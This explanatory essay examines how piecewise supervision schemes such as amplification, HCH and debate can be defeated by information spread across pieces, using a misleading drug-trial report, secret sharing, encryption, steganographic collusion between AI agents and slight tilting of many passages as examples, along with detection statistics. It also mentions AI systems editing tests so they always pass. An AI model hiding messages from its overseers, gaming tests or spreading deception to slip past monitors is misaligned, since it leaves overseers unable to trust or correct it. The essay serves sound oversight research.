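# Adversarially distributed information: when every piece of an input looks innocent and the whole is not

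## What it means to judge a large input piece by piece

Piecewise judgement means judging a large input by combining verdicts on small pieces of it, with no judge seeing the whole. It matters in AI safety because several plans for supervising AI systems depend on it. In those plans, many copies of a model that imitates a human judge each answer one question about one small piece, such as a page, a step of an argument or a few lines of code, and a procedure turns their answers into a verdict. A local judge is a copy or person that sees only one piece. Adversarially distributed information is content that an adversary has arranged to defeat such a procedure, so that every piece looks innocent and only the combination is deceptive or harmful.

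### Why anyone would judge in pieces

The most obvious reason to judge a large input piece by piece is its size. A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 67 hours to read a million words once, and training an AI system takes many judgments. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider a language model that learns to write legal contracts. Someone would have to read a long contract carefully from end to end to produce one training label, a single mark of right or wrong from which the model learns. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Its paper and code contain many small decisions, and its instructions omit some of the rules it should follow, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising. They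 think even an expert would find the finished work very hard to judge directly.

People have no good way to check a language model's verdicts on questions they cannot answer themselves. This is a problem for using a model that can take in a very long input at once as the judge, and such a model may be just the kind of system that needs supervision. Developers can check a model that imitates a person by comparing its answers with a real person's, but only if the questions are small enough for the person to answer, which a question about a million words is not. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that on contained tasks, such as judging part of a transcript, developers have human answers to train on directly, and the questions the model gets later resemble the ones it was trained on.

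### Amplification and HCH

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to answer large questions by working through smaller ones. It uses amplification, which means building a stronger judge by having many copies of a weaker one work together on subquestions. A person, H, receives a question that is too hard and asks a model, X, a subquestion. H reads the answer, asks another subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds answers the original question. At the start X answers at random, so H is practically working alone. X then trains on the answers that H and the copies of X produced together. This makes X a better assistant, so the team gives better answers in the next round, and X trains on those too.

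Human time is scarce, so a second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to choose subquestions and combine the answers as H does. H′ is the local judge here, because it sees a sequence of questions and answers and never the whole text. Christiano and colleagues hope that H (or H′), when asked about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, can split the question without reading the document, split the parts again, and end with questions about isolated facts.

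Their experiments do not settle whether the hope is justified. They trained X on five puzzle-like tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-coded algorithm standing in for the human. X learned these almost as quickly as a model trained on the right answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. Christiano and colleagues concede that this provides no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real tasks. More seriously for this subject, a random procedure generated the networks and the other inputs, so nobody had arranged them to mislead. Their informal case for amplification also leaves out misleading inputs. They argue that coordinating copies of X should be easier than running a human organisation, partly because the copies have no politics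 or conflicting preferences. That may well be true, but the author of the document the copies are reading may still want to mislead them.

The limit of amplification is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". It describes a person who can put subquestions to copies of the same person, who can consult further copies, and so on. As Barnes explained to Filan, the intuition is that a good answer is the one a person would give with far more thought and resources, and that a tree made up entirely of people trying to give good answers should give trustworthy ones. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studies how to build large pieces of thinking out of small ones, starts from a practical case, a worker with fifteen minutes who can call on other fifteen-minute workers. Workers pass large data to each other as a pointer, a label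 that the next worker can open or pass on unopened. A worker who has to summarise a book, for example, sees its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. HCH is the case with no cap on the number of calls.

The decomposition tree only generates training data for X, and the finished X may handle problems in a completely different, more holistic way. So if a deception gets past the local judges, X learns during training to give their wrong answer.

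### One report, from the root to the leaves and back

Suppose a drug company submits a 300-page report on a clinical trial, and we want to know whether the report is honest. Nobody has time to read all 300 pages, so we use a decomposition tree, a tree of questions and subquestions through which local judges pass answers up to a final answer. The root is the question about the whole report. It has ten subquestions, one for each thirty-page chapter, and each of those has thirty more, one for each page. Each page-level question is whether the page agrees with the data table it cites. These 300 questions are the leaves of the tree, and a local judge can answer any of them alone, using only the page and the table.

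Each judge then passes its answer up the tree. The judge of page 212 finds that the page agrees with its table and answers yes. The judge of chapter eight receives thirty such answers and none of the text. The aggregator is the rule that combines the answers to subquestions into an answer to their parent question. In this tree it is a logical AND, so a chapter is judged honest if every page is. All thirty answers are yes, so the judge of chapter eight also answers yes. The judge at the root receives a yes from all ten chapters and approves the report. Only 300 of the tree's 311 questions were answered by reading the text.

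Other aggregators are possible, such as the majority vote that Li and colleagues use for claims that rest on many published papers, where one bad paper should not overturn the conclusion. In their formal version, every question splits into q subquestions and the tree is d levels deep, so it has qᵈ leaves. Cleverer schemes are attractive because they avoid visiting most of the leaves.

Theorists replace the person at a leaf with a judgement oracle, a black box O that takes one small question u and returns one bit O(u), 1 for yes and 0 for no. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the program that calls the oracle stands for a plan in ordinary language, and each call stands for asking a person one question. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) keeps this convention and also counts a lookup in an external database as a query. The number of queries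 then measures how much human attention a scheme uses, and the goal in most of this theory is to keep that number small.

### Debate

Debate is a supervision method in which two AI systems argue for opposed answers and a limited judge decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of choosing a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali; the first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows a single path down the tree, whereas amplification works through all of it, and relies on the opponents to have picked the path on which a lie would show. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In their one machine experiment, a classifier that saw six random pixels of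 a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time; when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. Obfuscated arguments are another problem. These are long arguments for a false claim in which neither side can locate the few false steps.

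### The question

Now suppose the drug company is dishonest. On page 40 it says that, for safety, doctors withdraw any patient whose condition worsens in the first month. On page 212 it reports its main result, that 90% of the patients who completed the trial improved. Both pages agree with their tables, and an honest report might contain either. A reader who sees both pages can tell that the company removed many of its failures before calculating the 90%. No reader in the tree sees both, so the misleading report is approved even though all 300 answers are correct.

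In general terms, let an input x consist of pieces x₁, …, xₙ. A local judge answers a question about piece xᵢ with aᵢ, and the aggregators together turn these answers into a verdict A(a₁, …, aₙ). Write L(x) for the correct verdict on the whole. Can an adversary choose x so that every local answer is correct and A(a₁, …, aₙ) still differs from L(x)? (Where the judges check only a sample of the pieces, the condition covers the answers they actually give.)

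This problem differs from ordinary error because the local answers are all correct. If each judge in the example had an independent 1% chance of making a mistake, all 300 answers would be right only about 5% of the time. Ought also worries that the more calls a system makes to a worker, the more likely one is to fail. Asking several judges about each page and taking the majority answer helps against random mistakes, but it doesn't help against the drug company, because ten judges reading page 212 would all give the same correct answer.

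Li and colleagues require an aggregator to return the right answer whenever it receives right answers to the subquestions. In a tree that meets this requirement, correct leaves guarantee a correct root, so an adversary cannot cause a wrong answer just by spreading information across the pieces. The definition doesn't establish whether anybody can find such a tree for an input that an adversary wrote, or whether the judges can tell a sound decomposition from an unsound one. Li and colleagues assume that human judgement can easily verify soundness, but many people would accept the rule "a report is honest if each of its pages is", which is false for the drug trial.

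Adding questions about pairs of pages can fix that tree, but there are 44,850 pairs, and if the company spreads its trick over three pages, there are 4,455,100 triples. Defenders of amplification would expect good judges to need only a few well-chosen questions. They may be right in this easy example, since a careful judge of page 212 could well ask what happened to the patients who did not complete the trial. A more skilful adversary would look for an arrangement in which no page gives a judge reason to ask that question.

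Ought imagines this failure in a large tree of workers where nobody sees the big picture and "none of them take actions that locally look like mistakes". As a remedy, it suggests a command that turns the whole tree into an object that additional workers can inspect. But each inspector also sees only a small part of that object, and Ought suspects that workers who could reason well about the whole tree this way might not have needed the remedy.

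The adversary succeeds in at least one setting. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a simulation with random noise at every step. A dishonest debater can choose the noise so that each step is plausible but the final outcome is wildly improbable. They sometimes saw how the honest debater could expose this, by pointing to a quantity that drifts in a way chance would not produce, but they doubted that such evidence exists in general and left the problem open.

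The adversary need not intend to deceive. Li and colleagues note that in slightly misconfigured training environments for programming, AI systems often end up editing the tests so that they always pass. Training that rewards approval tends to reinforce whatever wins approval, so a system could drift into producing work that satisfies the judge of every piece but fails as a whole. Li and colleagues' example of a social scientist with hundreds of subgroup statistics is similar, since each calculation can be correct and the fault lies in how many the scientist ran.

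### Two aims

So far the adversary has wanted a harmful whole approved, which can happen even when the judges work as intended. An adversary may also want to corrupt the judges with a text that makes them stop judging in good faith. If the judges are copies of one model, a text that works on one copy is likely to work on the others, and a corrupted judge can pass the text upward in its answer. The judgement oracle is a poor tool for studying this because Li and colleagues define the correct answer at a leaf as whatever the oracle returns, so even a corrupted oracle's answer counts as correct.

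The two aims also call for different defences, and these conflict. Irving and colleagues thought it unlikely that a single short sentence could subvert a human judge, so they proposed keeping the debaters' statements short. Christiano's meta-execution is a similar plan to break up messages that could corrupt the judge. But a judge who sees less can also connect less, so shorter pages would help the drug company.

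A harmful input can be approved in three ways when it is judged piece by piece. Each piece alone may carry no information about whether the whole is harmful, so even a perfect judge with unlimited time would learn nothing from it. Each piece may carry a little evidence, too little for its judge to notice, although the pieces together are conclusive. Or there may be one decisive piece that the judges would recognise at once, but they never reach it because there are so many harmless ones.

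## A secret split into shares, none of which reveals anything

Secret sharing is a cryptographic technique that splits a message into pieces, called shares, which carry no information about the message until someone combines enough of them. People usually use it for protection, for instance when a company wants several executives to agree before anyone can use its signing key. It is the extreme case for piecewise judgement, because a judge, however clever, learns nothing about the message from a single share.

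### Three shares of a four-bit secret

A dealer can split the secret 1011 into three shares using XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The dealer picks two shares at random, say 0110 and 1100, and then computes a third so that XORing all three gives the secret. The first two give 1010, so the third has to be 0001. Anyone with all three shares can XOR them to recover 1011.

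Suppose someone holds only 0110 and 1100. If the secret were 0000, the missing share would be 1010. If it were 1111, the missing share would be 0101. Each of the sixteen possible secrets is consistent with exactly one missing share, so the two known shares rule out none of them. They don't make any secret more likely either, because the dealer's random choice makes all 256 possible pairs of strings equally probable, whichever two shares we look at and whatever the secret is.

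### Shamir's threshold scheme

The XOR scheme needs every share, so the secret can't be recovered if one is lost. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks they need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, which none of that group can open, and each scientist carries 252 keys. Shamir replaces the locks with a (k, n) threshold scheme, which splits the secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing.

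For k = 2, the scheme uses a straight line, which takes two points to determine. The dealer draws a line whose height at x = 0 is the secret and hands out other points on it. Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. With the prime 11, the secret 7 and a random slope of 3, the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x. The first share is f(1) = 10. The second is f(2) = 13, which leaves remainder 2. Someone with both shares subtracts the first from the second to get the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11, then subtracts the slope from the first share to get the secret, f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7.

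Someone with only f(1) = 10 can draw one line for every candidate secret. The secret 0 needs slope 10, the secret 7 needs slope 3, and the secret 10 needs slope 0. The dealer chose the slope at random from 0 to 10, so all eleven candidates fit equally well. The dealer must allow a slope of 0, because otherwise the holder of this share could rule out the secret 10.

The general proof uses the same argument with curves instead of lines. The dealer uses a polynomial f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹, where a₀ is the secret and the other coefficients are random numbers from 0 to p − 1, for a prime p larger than both the secret and n. Suppose an opponent holds k − 1 shares and considers a candidate secret s. Those shares and the point (0, s) make k points, and exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1 or less passes through them. So for every s, exactly one of the pᵏ⁻¹ equally likely choices of coefficients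 produces the opponent's shares. The probability of seeing those shares is therefore 1/pᵏ⁻¹ whatever the secret is, so by Bayes' rule, seeing them doesn't change the probability of any candidate. An opponent who was 90% sure that the secret was 7 before seeing the shares is still 90% sure afterwards. Fewer than k − 1 shares cannot reveal more, since an opponent with k − 1 could always ignore some. The proof holds however much time or computing power the opponent has.

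The shares are also small. For a 300-page document, the prime could be 307, and each page would carry one number between 0 and 306. For a longer secret, Shamir suggests cutting it into blocks and sharing each block separately.

### What a tree can do with empty pieces

If an adversary puts one share on each page, every local judge sees a page that carries no information about the secret, but some tree of local judges could still find it.

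The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. If you know all but one of the bits in a random string, the parity is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because it depends on the missing bit. A tree whose nodes each see only two bits can nevertheless compute it. Take the string 10110010. Four local judges XOR the pairs 10, 11, 00 and 10 and pass up 1, 0, 0 and 1. Two more judges XOR those answers in pairs and pass up 1 and 1. The root XORs these and returns 0, which is correct because the string has four ones. A million bits would need about twenty levels. A tree can combine Shamir's shares in much the same way, because the secret is always a weighted sum of k shares, which can be added in small steps. In the example, the sum is 2f(1) − f(2) = 20 − 2 = 18, which leaves remainder 7.

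The parity tree succeeds because its leaves report what they have read. In the drug company's case, each leaf reported a verdict on its own page, and the aggregator was AND. If we ask the judges who hold the shares 0110, 1100 and 0001 for the same kind of verdict, each will correctly answer that its share looks harmless, and the AND will approve the input. The pieces are equally informative in both trees, but the trees differ in the question each leaf receives and the rule that combines the answers. A defender of amplification can therefore fairly say that secret sharing is an objection only to trees that collect opinions about pieces, not to piecewise judgement as such.

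Even with the right tree, the recovered message may itself be long. If it is a fifty-page plan, the judges have to divide and judge that text too.

### When nobody knows which pieces to combine

The judges in the parity tree knew that every bit counted and that they should combine the bits with XOR. Suppose instead that 40 pages each contain a random-looking string, and that the secret is the XOR of an unknown subset of those strings, while the rest are decoys. Forty strings have 2⁴⁰ subsets, or about 1.1 × 10¹². A person who tried one subset a minute would need about two million years, though a computer that tried a million a second would finish in under two weeks. With 300 pages there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, too many for any computer to try.

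The searcher must also be able to recognise the right secret. If each string has only four bits, there are sixteen possible results, and on average about 69 billion of the 2⁴⁰ subsets produce each one. The search then finds every possible secret, with no reason to prefer any of them. It works only if the strings are long enough that a wrong combination almost never reads as language.

The task is easier than these counts suggest, because XOR has so much structure. In ASCII, a common code for English text, every character takes eight bits and the first is always 0. Each character of the hidden message therefore gives a linear equation about which pages belong to the subset. With somewhat more than 40 characters, a computer can solve the equations by ordinary elimination and find the right pages in a fraction of a second. For 300 pages, it needs a little over 300 characters. A huge number of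 combinations doesn't protect the message if there is a shortcut for searching them, so an adversary needs a way of combining pieces that has no known shortcut.

### Encryption and the judge who reads everything

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, and anyone who has the key can easily unscramble it. A typical key has 128 bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a machine that tested a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Cryptographers believe, though nobody has proved it, that no method of breaking a well-designed scheme is much faster than trying every key. They also believe that without the key, no efficient procedure can tell the scrambled text from random bits noticeably better than guessing.

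An efficient procedure here is any procedure that runs in a realistic amount of time. This includes a tree of local judges, if it is small enough to run, and a single judge who reads the entire document. If the adversary encrypts a plan and keeps the key out of the document, the single judge fails as badly as the tree does. This is a serious problem for supervision, but dividing the input among judges does not cause it.

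A reader can fail to recover a secret because information is missing or because the search for the key is infeasible. Someone with two of the three XOR shares is missing information, and even unlimited computing power would not help them without the page that holds the third. Someone who holds the whole of a long encrypted plan has enough information to determine what it says, because almost certainly only one key turns the text into sensible prose. A judge with unlimited time would find that key, but the search is infeasible in practice, and more pages of the same document would not help.

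HCH belongs with the unlimited judges. To find out whether any key decrypts the text, a person in HCH can ask one copy about the keys beginning with 0 and another about those beginning with 1. Each copy splits its half again, and after 128 levels each leaf tests a single key. This tree gives the right answer, but it has 2¹²⁸ leaves. A proof that HCH would catch a deception therefore doesn't show that a tree anyone could run would catch it.

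### Decoders, rewriting and provenance

A scrambled plan does nothing until somebody decodes it. Encryption is therefore useless to the drug company, which needs doctors, who have no key, to read and believe that 90% of patients improved. It is useful to an adversary who wants to hide something from the judges and either has an accomplice to read it, such as a person or another AI system, or submits a program that will unpack the hidden part and run it. The program's unpacking code is part of the input, so a judge who sees a line that assembles data from forty files and executes the result can object to it without knowing what the data contain. An accomplice's decoder is outside the input, so judges can't find it by reading the input.

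The judges could also refuse anything that looks random. This would block almost no legitimate contracts, since there is no reason to put random-looking text in a contract. The rule is harder to apply to a clinical trial report, because the report lists which patients received the drug and which received a placebo, and that list is supposed to be random. Photographs, compressed files and the last digits of laboratory readings also look random or nearly so.

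The judges could rewrite such material instead of refusing it, by rounding the readings and paraphrasing the text. Altering one share ruins the XOR scheme, but Shamir designed threshold schemes to survive accidents. With a threshold of k and 2k − 1 shares, the owner can lose any k − 1 shares and still recover the secret, so a message spread over 299 pages with a threshold of 150 survives the loss of any 149. If the recipient can tell which pages were altered, then to destroy the message the judges have to spoil at least 150 pages, just over half, without changing anything the reader needs.

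A third possibility is to ask where the material came from. If a regulator supplied the random numbers for the trial's placebo list, the company could not hide a message in it. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, discusses a similar idea, rewarding an AI agent for making its choices in a provably random way. It says this probably does not extend to problems very different from the one that prompted it. The discussion there also compares hidden messages with sudoku. An agent that has solved a sudoku can justify its answer, and a supervisor can easily reward it for doing so. With a hidden message, there can be a short proof that the output is bad, but there is no short proof that it is good. In the encrypted case, anyone with the key can prove that a plan is there, but an honest author has no comparable way to prove that a page of noise does not contain one.

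### Judging the computation that wrote the text

Whoever encrypted the plan had it in readable form first, so a supervisor who could see how the author produced the document would not need to break the encryption. Informed oversight is the task of giving a supervisor enough of the author's knowledge to judge its output. Christiano's essay *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define how much knowledge is enough, and calls this property ascription universality.

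The definition compares a question-answering system, A[C], with a computation C that it has to supervise. We find out what A[C] believes by asking it. We can't rely on asking C, which may answer dishonestly or not answer questions at all, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, if a chess program makes a certain move, we might assume that it is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position. If a program returns 1 for a number and would have returned 0 had the number been composite, we might say that it knows the number is prime. A[C]'s beliefs have to be at least as good as those that any of these methods ascribes to C.

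To say what "at least as well" means, Christiano takes the standpoint of a particular observer, whose expectations he writes as 𝔼. Let 𝔼¹ stand for the beliefs of A[C] and 𝔼² for the beliefs ascribed to C. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

In words, whatever the observer learns about what A[C] and C believe, its best estimate of X is the estimate it expects A[C] to give. Suppose A[C] puts the chance that a document hides a harmful plan at 2%, and the most natural reading of C's behaviour puts it at 95%. An observer for whom A[C] dominates C would go with 2%. This is reasonable only if A[C] has already taken into account everything C has worked out. If A[C] dominates C for every C, it is ascription universal.

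Christiano's example in the comments is a computation that proposes a design for a computer with a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control. If the backdoor will work, then A[C] will know about it. C may occasionally get lucky with an assumption that A[C] considers silly, but Christiano claims that the observer has no reason to expect C to find an attack that A[C] would miss. Selecting among a very large number of computations might still turn up one that succeeds, in which case he would have the overseer examine the whole process, including the selection.

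Such an overseer would deal with the encrypted plan, if anyone could build one. Christiano suggests several candidates, including versions of HCH and debate that can inspect a neural network while it trains, but thinks none is plausibly universal without further ideas. *Towards formalizing universality* also identifies a problem that matters a great deal for local judges. People have some knowledge and skill that they can use only on large inputs. If each person in HCH may see only a small piece, HCH can't use that knowledge and no longer dominates the beliefs of an observer who can. One could instead judge the system from the standpoint of an observer who also sees only small pieces, but then someone has to decide whether that standpoint is good enough. Christiano thinks this is probably all right, though subtle.

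The beliefs may also be hard to read even when every step of C is open to inspection. Christiano's example is a program that simulates a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation determines a great deal about them, but someone has to discover which arrangements of atoms are Alice. Christiano hopes that finding such a translation is not much harder than finding the program. For ordinary models of the physical world, that seems plausible to me, but no more than plausible. For encrypted text it is false by design, because a good cipher is easy to run but its key is very hard to find. An overseer therefore has to see the plan at a stage when it was still readable. If C only copied scrambled text from elsewhere, inspecting C's workings won't reveal the plan.

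### When the hidden content is ordinary prose

The shares and encrypted text described so far look like noise, but they can also be made to look like ordinary writing. *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, a talk about AI systems that hide messages from a supervisor, describes text that looks like ordinary communication but contains a secret message. A writer often has two equally good ways to say something, and the choice between them can encode one bit. If a page offers twenty such choices, a 300-page report can hold 6,000 bits, or about 750 characters of plain text.

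Refusing random-looking material doesn't help here, because no page looks random. Paraphrasing the report still works against a message that depends on the wording, because the words are chosen again. It fails if the message depends on the substance, such as which trials the report mentions and in what order, because a faithful paraphrase must keep those. The scheme still needs a decoder, and it still can't fool a reader who has no key. Asking about the report's origin becomes harder, because an author can give a plausible reason for almost any sentence, and a supervisor would want to see the author's actual reasons.

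The drug company's pages 40 and 212 contain no hidden message, and a perfect paraphrase of both would be just as misleading. Of the replies above, only inquiry into origins helps with them. If the company planned the trick, its plans are somewhere in its records, and an overseer who dominated the company's beliefs would know about them. An AI system that drifted into the same arrangement because training rewarded approval may never have had a readable plan. Christiano would then have the overseer examine the training as well, but he says he worries much more about computations that work for reasons nobody can state than about agents that deliberately design other agents.

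## Ten thousand passages, each only slightly suspicious

A single share of a secret gives a judge no evidence, but most deceptions leave some trace in every piece. Suppose the drug company submits its complete 10,000-passage file on the drug, and its writers have tilted every passage slightly in the drug's favour. They rounded one figure up, called a side effect mild where another writer might have called it moderate, and put a disappointing result at the end of a long sentence. Honest writers sometimes do all of these things, so a judge who sees only one passage has no good reason to object to it. A doctor who reads the whole file will still think better of the drug than she should.

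This is a sum-threshold attack, an attempt to produce a large effect through many actions that are each too small for anyone to object to. The effect on the doctor depends on the sum of the tilts, but each judge objects only if a single tilt passes a threshold. If the writers had put the whole tilt into one passage, its judge would have noticed immediately.

### Scores, alarms and single bits

Suppose each local judge gives its passage a suspicion score, with higher scores for passages that lean more towards the drug. In an honest file, the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (a measure of how far scores typically fall from their mean). In the tilted file, each score has a mean of 0.1 instead.

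A judge learns very little from one score. If half of all files are tilted, a judge who sees one passage will correctly guess whether its file is tilted about 52% of the time. Only about one honest passage in 740 scores above 3, but a score of 3 is just 1.34 times as likely in a tilted file as in an honest one, so it should raise the judge's estimate that the file is tilted from 50% to 57%.

The scores are far more informative when added together. The sum of 10,000 honest scores has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. The tilt adds 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 to the sum, which is 10 standard deviations. An honest file would practically never produce a shift that large by chance.

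Now suppose the judges report only clearly suspicious passages, those scoring above 3. An honest file produces about 13.5 of these alarms on average and the tilted file about 18.7. Since the number varies by about 3.7 from one honest file to another, 19 alarms would not be unusual. A supervisor who rejected every file with 20 or more alarms would reject 6% of honest files and catch only 41% of tilted ones. Using only the highest score in each file works no better, because that score is about 3.85 in an honest file and 3.95 in a tilted one, and it varies by about 0.3 from file to file.

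The judges can do much better with a lower threshold, even if each of them still sends only one bit:

| Judges report scores above | Reports, honest file | Reports, tilted file | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,398 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 1,587 | 1,841 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 228 | 287 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 18.7 | 1.4 |

The judges read the same passages and form the same scores in every row. Most of the evidence survives when each judge reports only whether its passage scores above or below the honest median, but most of it is lost when each judge stays silent unless it is nearly sure.

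Even a supervisor who pools every score perfectly cannot catch very small tilts. If the company reduces the tilt to 0.01 per passage, the total tilt falls from 1,000 to 100, which is only one standard deviation of the sum and looks like chance. The total tilt the company can hide grows with the square root of the number of passages, so in a file four times as long it can hide twice as much in total but half as much per passage.

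### Messages that make poor verdicts

Engineers call the problem of choosing what to report decentralised detection. Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection* reviews a model in which many sensors each make an observation and send a short message to a fusion centre, which decides between several hypotheses. The sensors correspond to local judges and the fusion centre to the aggregator. The model usually assumes that the observations are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. With two hypotheses, an optimal strategy for each sensor is then to calculate how much more likely its observation is under one than under the other, and report where this ratio falls relative to fixed thresholds. Tsitsiklis credits Tenney and Sandell with proving the essential result in 1981, for two sensors with one-bit messages.

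The thresholds have to suit the fusion centre, even if they make a sensor look incompetent. Tsitsiklis warns that the best messages may be "very poor when viewed as local decisions". In the drug file, the most useful one-bit report is roughly "above 0", even though judges would send it about 5,000 times for a perfectly honest file. Suppose instead that one file in a hundred is tilted, and we train each judge to say whether its file is tilted from one passage alone. A judge should say yes only if its passage outweighs the odds of 99 to 1 against, which would take a score above 46. No passage will score that high, so every judge always says no. Each judge is then as accurate as one passage allows, but the aggregator gets no information from the answers.

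This is a problem for any plan that trains each local judge to be accurate on its own. The fix is simple, though, because the judges only need to be asked a different question. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that with two hypotheses and one-bit messages, a large number of identical sensors can all use the same threshold with negligible loss. Judges that are copies of one model can therefore all receive the same instruction. With only a few sensors, different thresholds can work better, even when the sensors are identical.

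The arrangement of the judges also matters. When every sensor reports directly to the fusion centre, Tsitsiklis shows that the probability of error can fall exponentially with the number of sensors. In a long chain, where each sensor combines its own observation with one bit from its predecessor and passes one bit on, the error generally falls much more slowly. It never falls below a certain level if no single observation can favour either hypothesis by more than some fixed factor. Marks out of ten would meet this condition if every mark can occur in both kinds of file. One bit can't record whether the judges so far were nearly certain or nearly undecided, so the next judge doesn't know how much weight to give it.

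In a decomposition tree, the judges can pool some evidence before anyone gives a verdict. If the drug file is divided into 100 chapters of 100 passages, a judge for each chapter can add up its scores. The tilt raises each chapter's sum by 10, which is one standard deviation. If the chapter judges raise an alarm only when the sum is more than three standard deviations above its mean in an honest file, the chance of at least one alarm is 13% in an honest file and 90% in a tilted one. The same threshold was nearly useless when applied to single passages.

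### When the company alters only a few passages

The company could also leave most passages alone and alter a few of them more heavily. A statistical method called higher criticism deals with this case. Its name comes from John Tukey, who introduced it with a story that Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, retell. A young psychologist runs 250 significance tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level, until a senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole collection of tests, by measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds what chance would produce. For n tests at significance level α, the statistic is

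HC = √n × (fraction significant − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

The psychologist's value is −0.44. The last column of the table above gives the statistic's average value for the tilted file at four choices of α. Donoho and Jin calculate the statistic at every level α up to some maximum and take the largest value, so the supervisor doesn't have to guess which level will show the difference.

In their model, a fraction ε = n⁻ᵝ of the n scores come from a bell curve with mean μ = √(2r log n), and the rest have mean 0. A larger β means fewer altered scores, and a larger r means heavier alterations. They take β between ½ and 1, which for 10,000 passages means between 1 and 100 altered ones. As n grows, a sharp boundary appears at

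ρ(β) = β − ½ for ½ < β ≤ ¾, and ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for ¾ < β < 1.

If r is above ρ(β), an ideal test that uses the true values of r and β almost never makes a mistake. If r is below it, every test fails. Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism succeeds wherever r is above the boundary, even though it isn't given r or β. Fisher's method, which adds up the evidence from all the tests, fails throughout this range because the altered scores are too few to affect the total. Looking only at the highest score works as well as any other method when fewer than about ten passages in 10,000 are altered. Between ten and a hundred, it requires heavier alterations than higher criticism does. These results hold for very large n, and Donoho and Jin caution that the sample needed close to the boundary can be enormous.

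In part of the detectable region, a supervisor can tell that somebody altered the file but not which passages. For example, one of Donoho and Jin's simulations has a million scores, of which 1,000, representing the altered passages, have a mean of about 2.04. In their theory, the difference is clearest about twice as far out, at 4.07, because unaltered scores become rare faster than altered ones do. About 23 scores exceed 4.07 in an unaltered file and about 44 in the altered one, a difference of more than four standard deviations. The supervisor can therefore be confident that the file was altered, but about 23 of the 44 high-scoring passages are unaltered, and the other 979 altered passages are mixed in with nearly a million unaltered ones.

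How much this matters depends on the supervisor's purpose. A supervisor training an AI system needs only a verdict on the whole file and can withhold a reward without identifying a bad passage. A regulator accusing a company will probably have to point to a specific passage, and the company can plausibly explain whichever one the regulator chooses.

### Knowing what to add up

All these calculations assume that the supervisor knows how honest passages score. Statisticians have relaxed part of this assumption. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, find the detection boundary for distributions much more general than the bell curve, and show that higher criticism remains optimal under mild conditions. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes tests by Arias-Castro and Wang for scores whose honest distribution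 is unknown but symmetric. Symmetry alone doesn't help against a tilt in every passage, because adding 0.1 to all the scores leaves them symmetric around a new centre. To detect that shift, the supervisor has to know the honest mean to well within 0.1.

That may be hard, because the judges could be a little harsher on this kind of document than on others, and pooling magnifies a shared error just as it magnifies a real tilt. If the errors in the scores have a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the average score is about 0.1 instead of 0.01, so the tilt is only one standard deviation instead of ten. Copies of the same model are likely to share errors, so this is probably a worse problem than the choice of messages. The supervisor can have the same judges score honest files of the same kind for comparison, which removes any error that is the same in both. Theory is less useful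 here, because Tsitsiklis notes that without independence, finding the best messages is computationally intractable even for two sensors.

The judges also need to know which direction is suspicious. Suppose the company tilts half of the passages towards the drug by 0.1 and the other half away from it by the same amount. The sum no longer shifts, and the number of scores above 0 stays at 5,000. Squaring the scores removes their signs, but the tilts add only 100 to a sum of squares whose standard deviation is 141. Direction matters less when the alterations are rare and heavy, and Donoho and Jin find the same detection boundary when such alterations can go either way.

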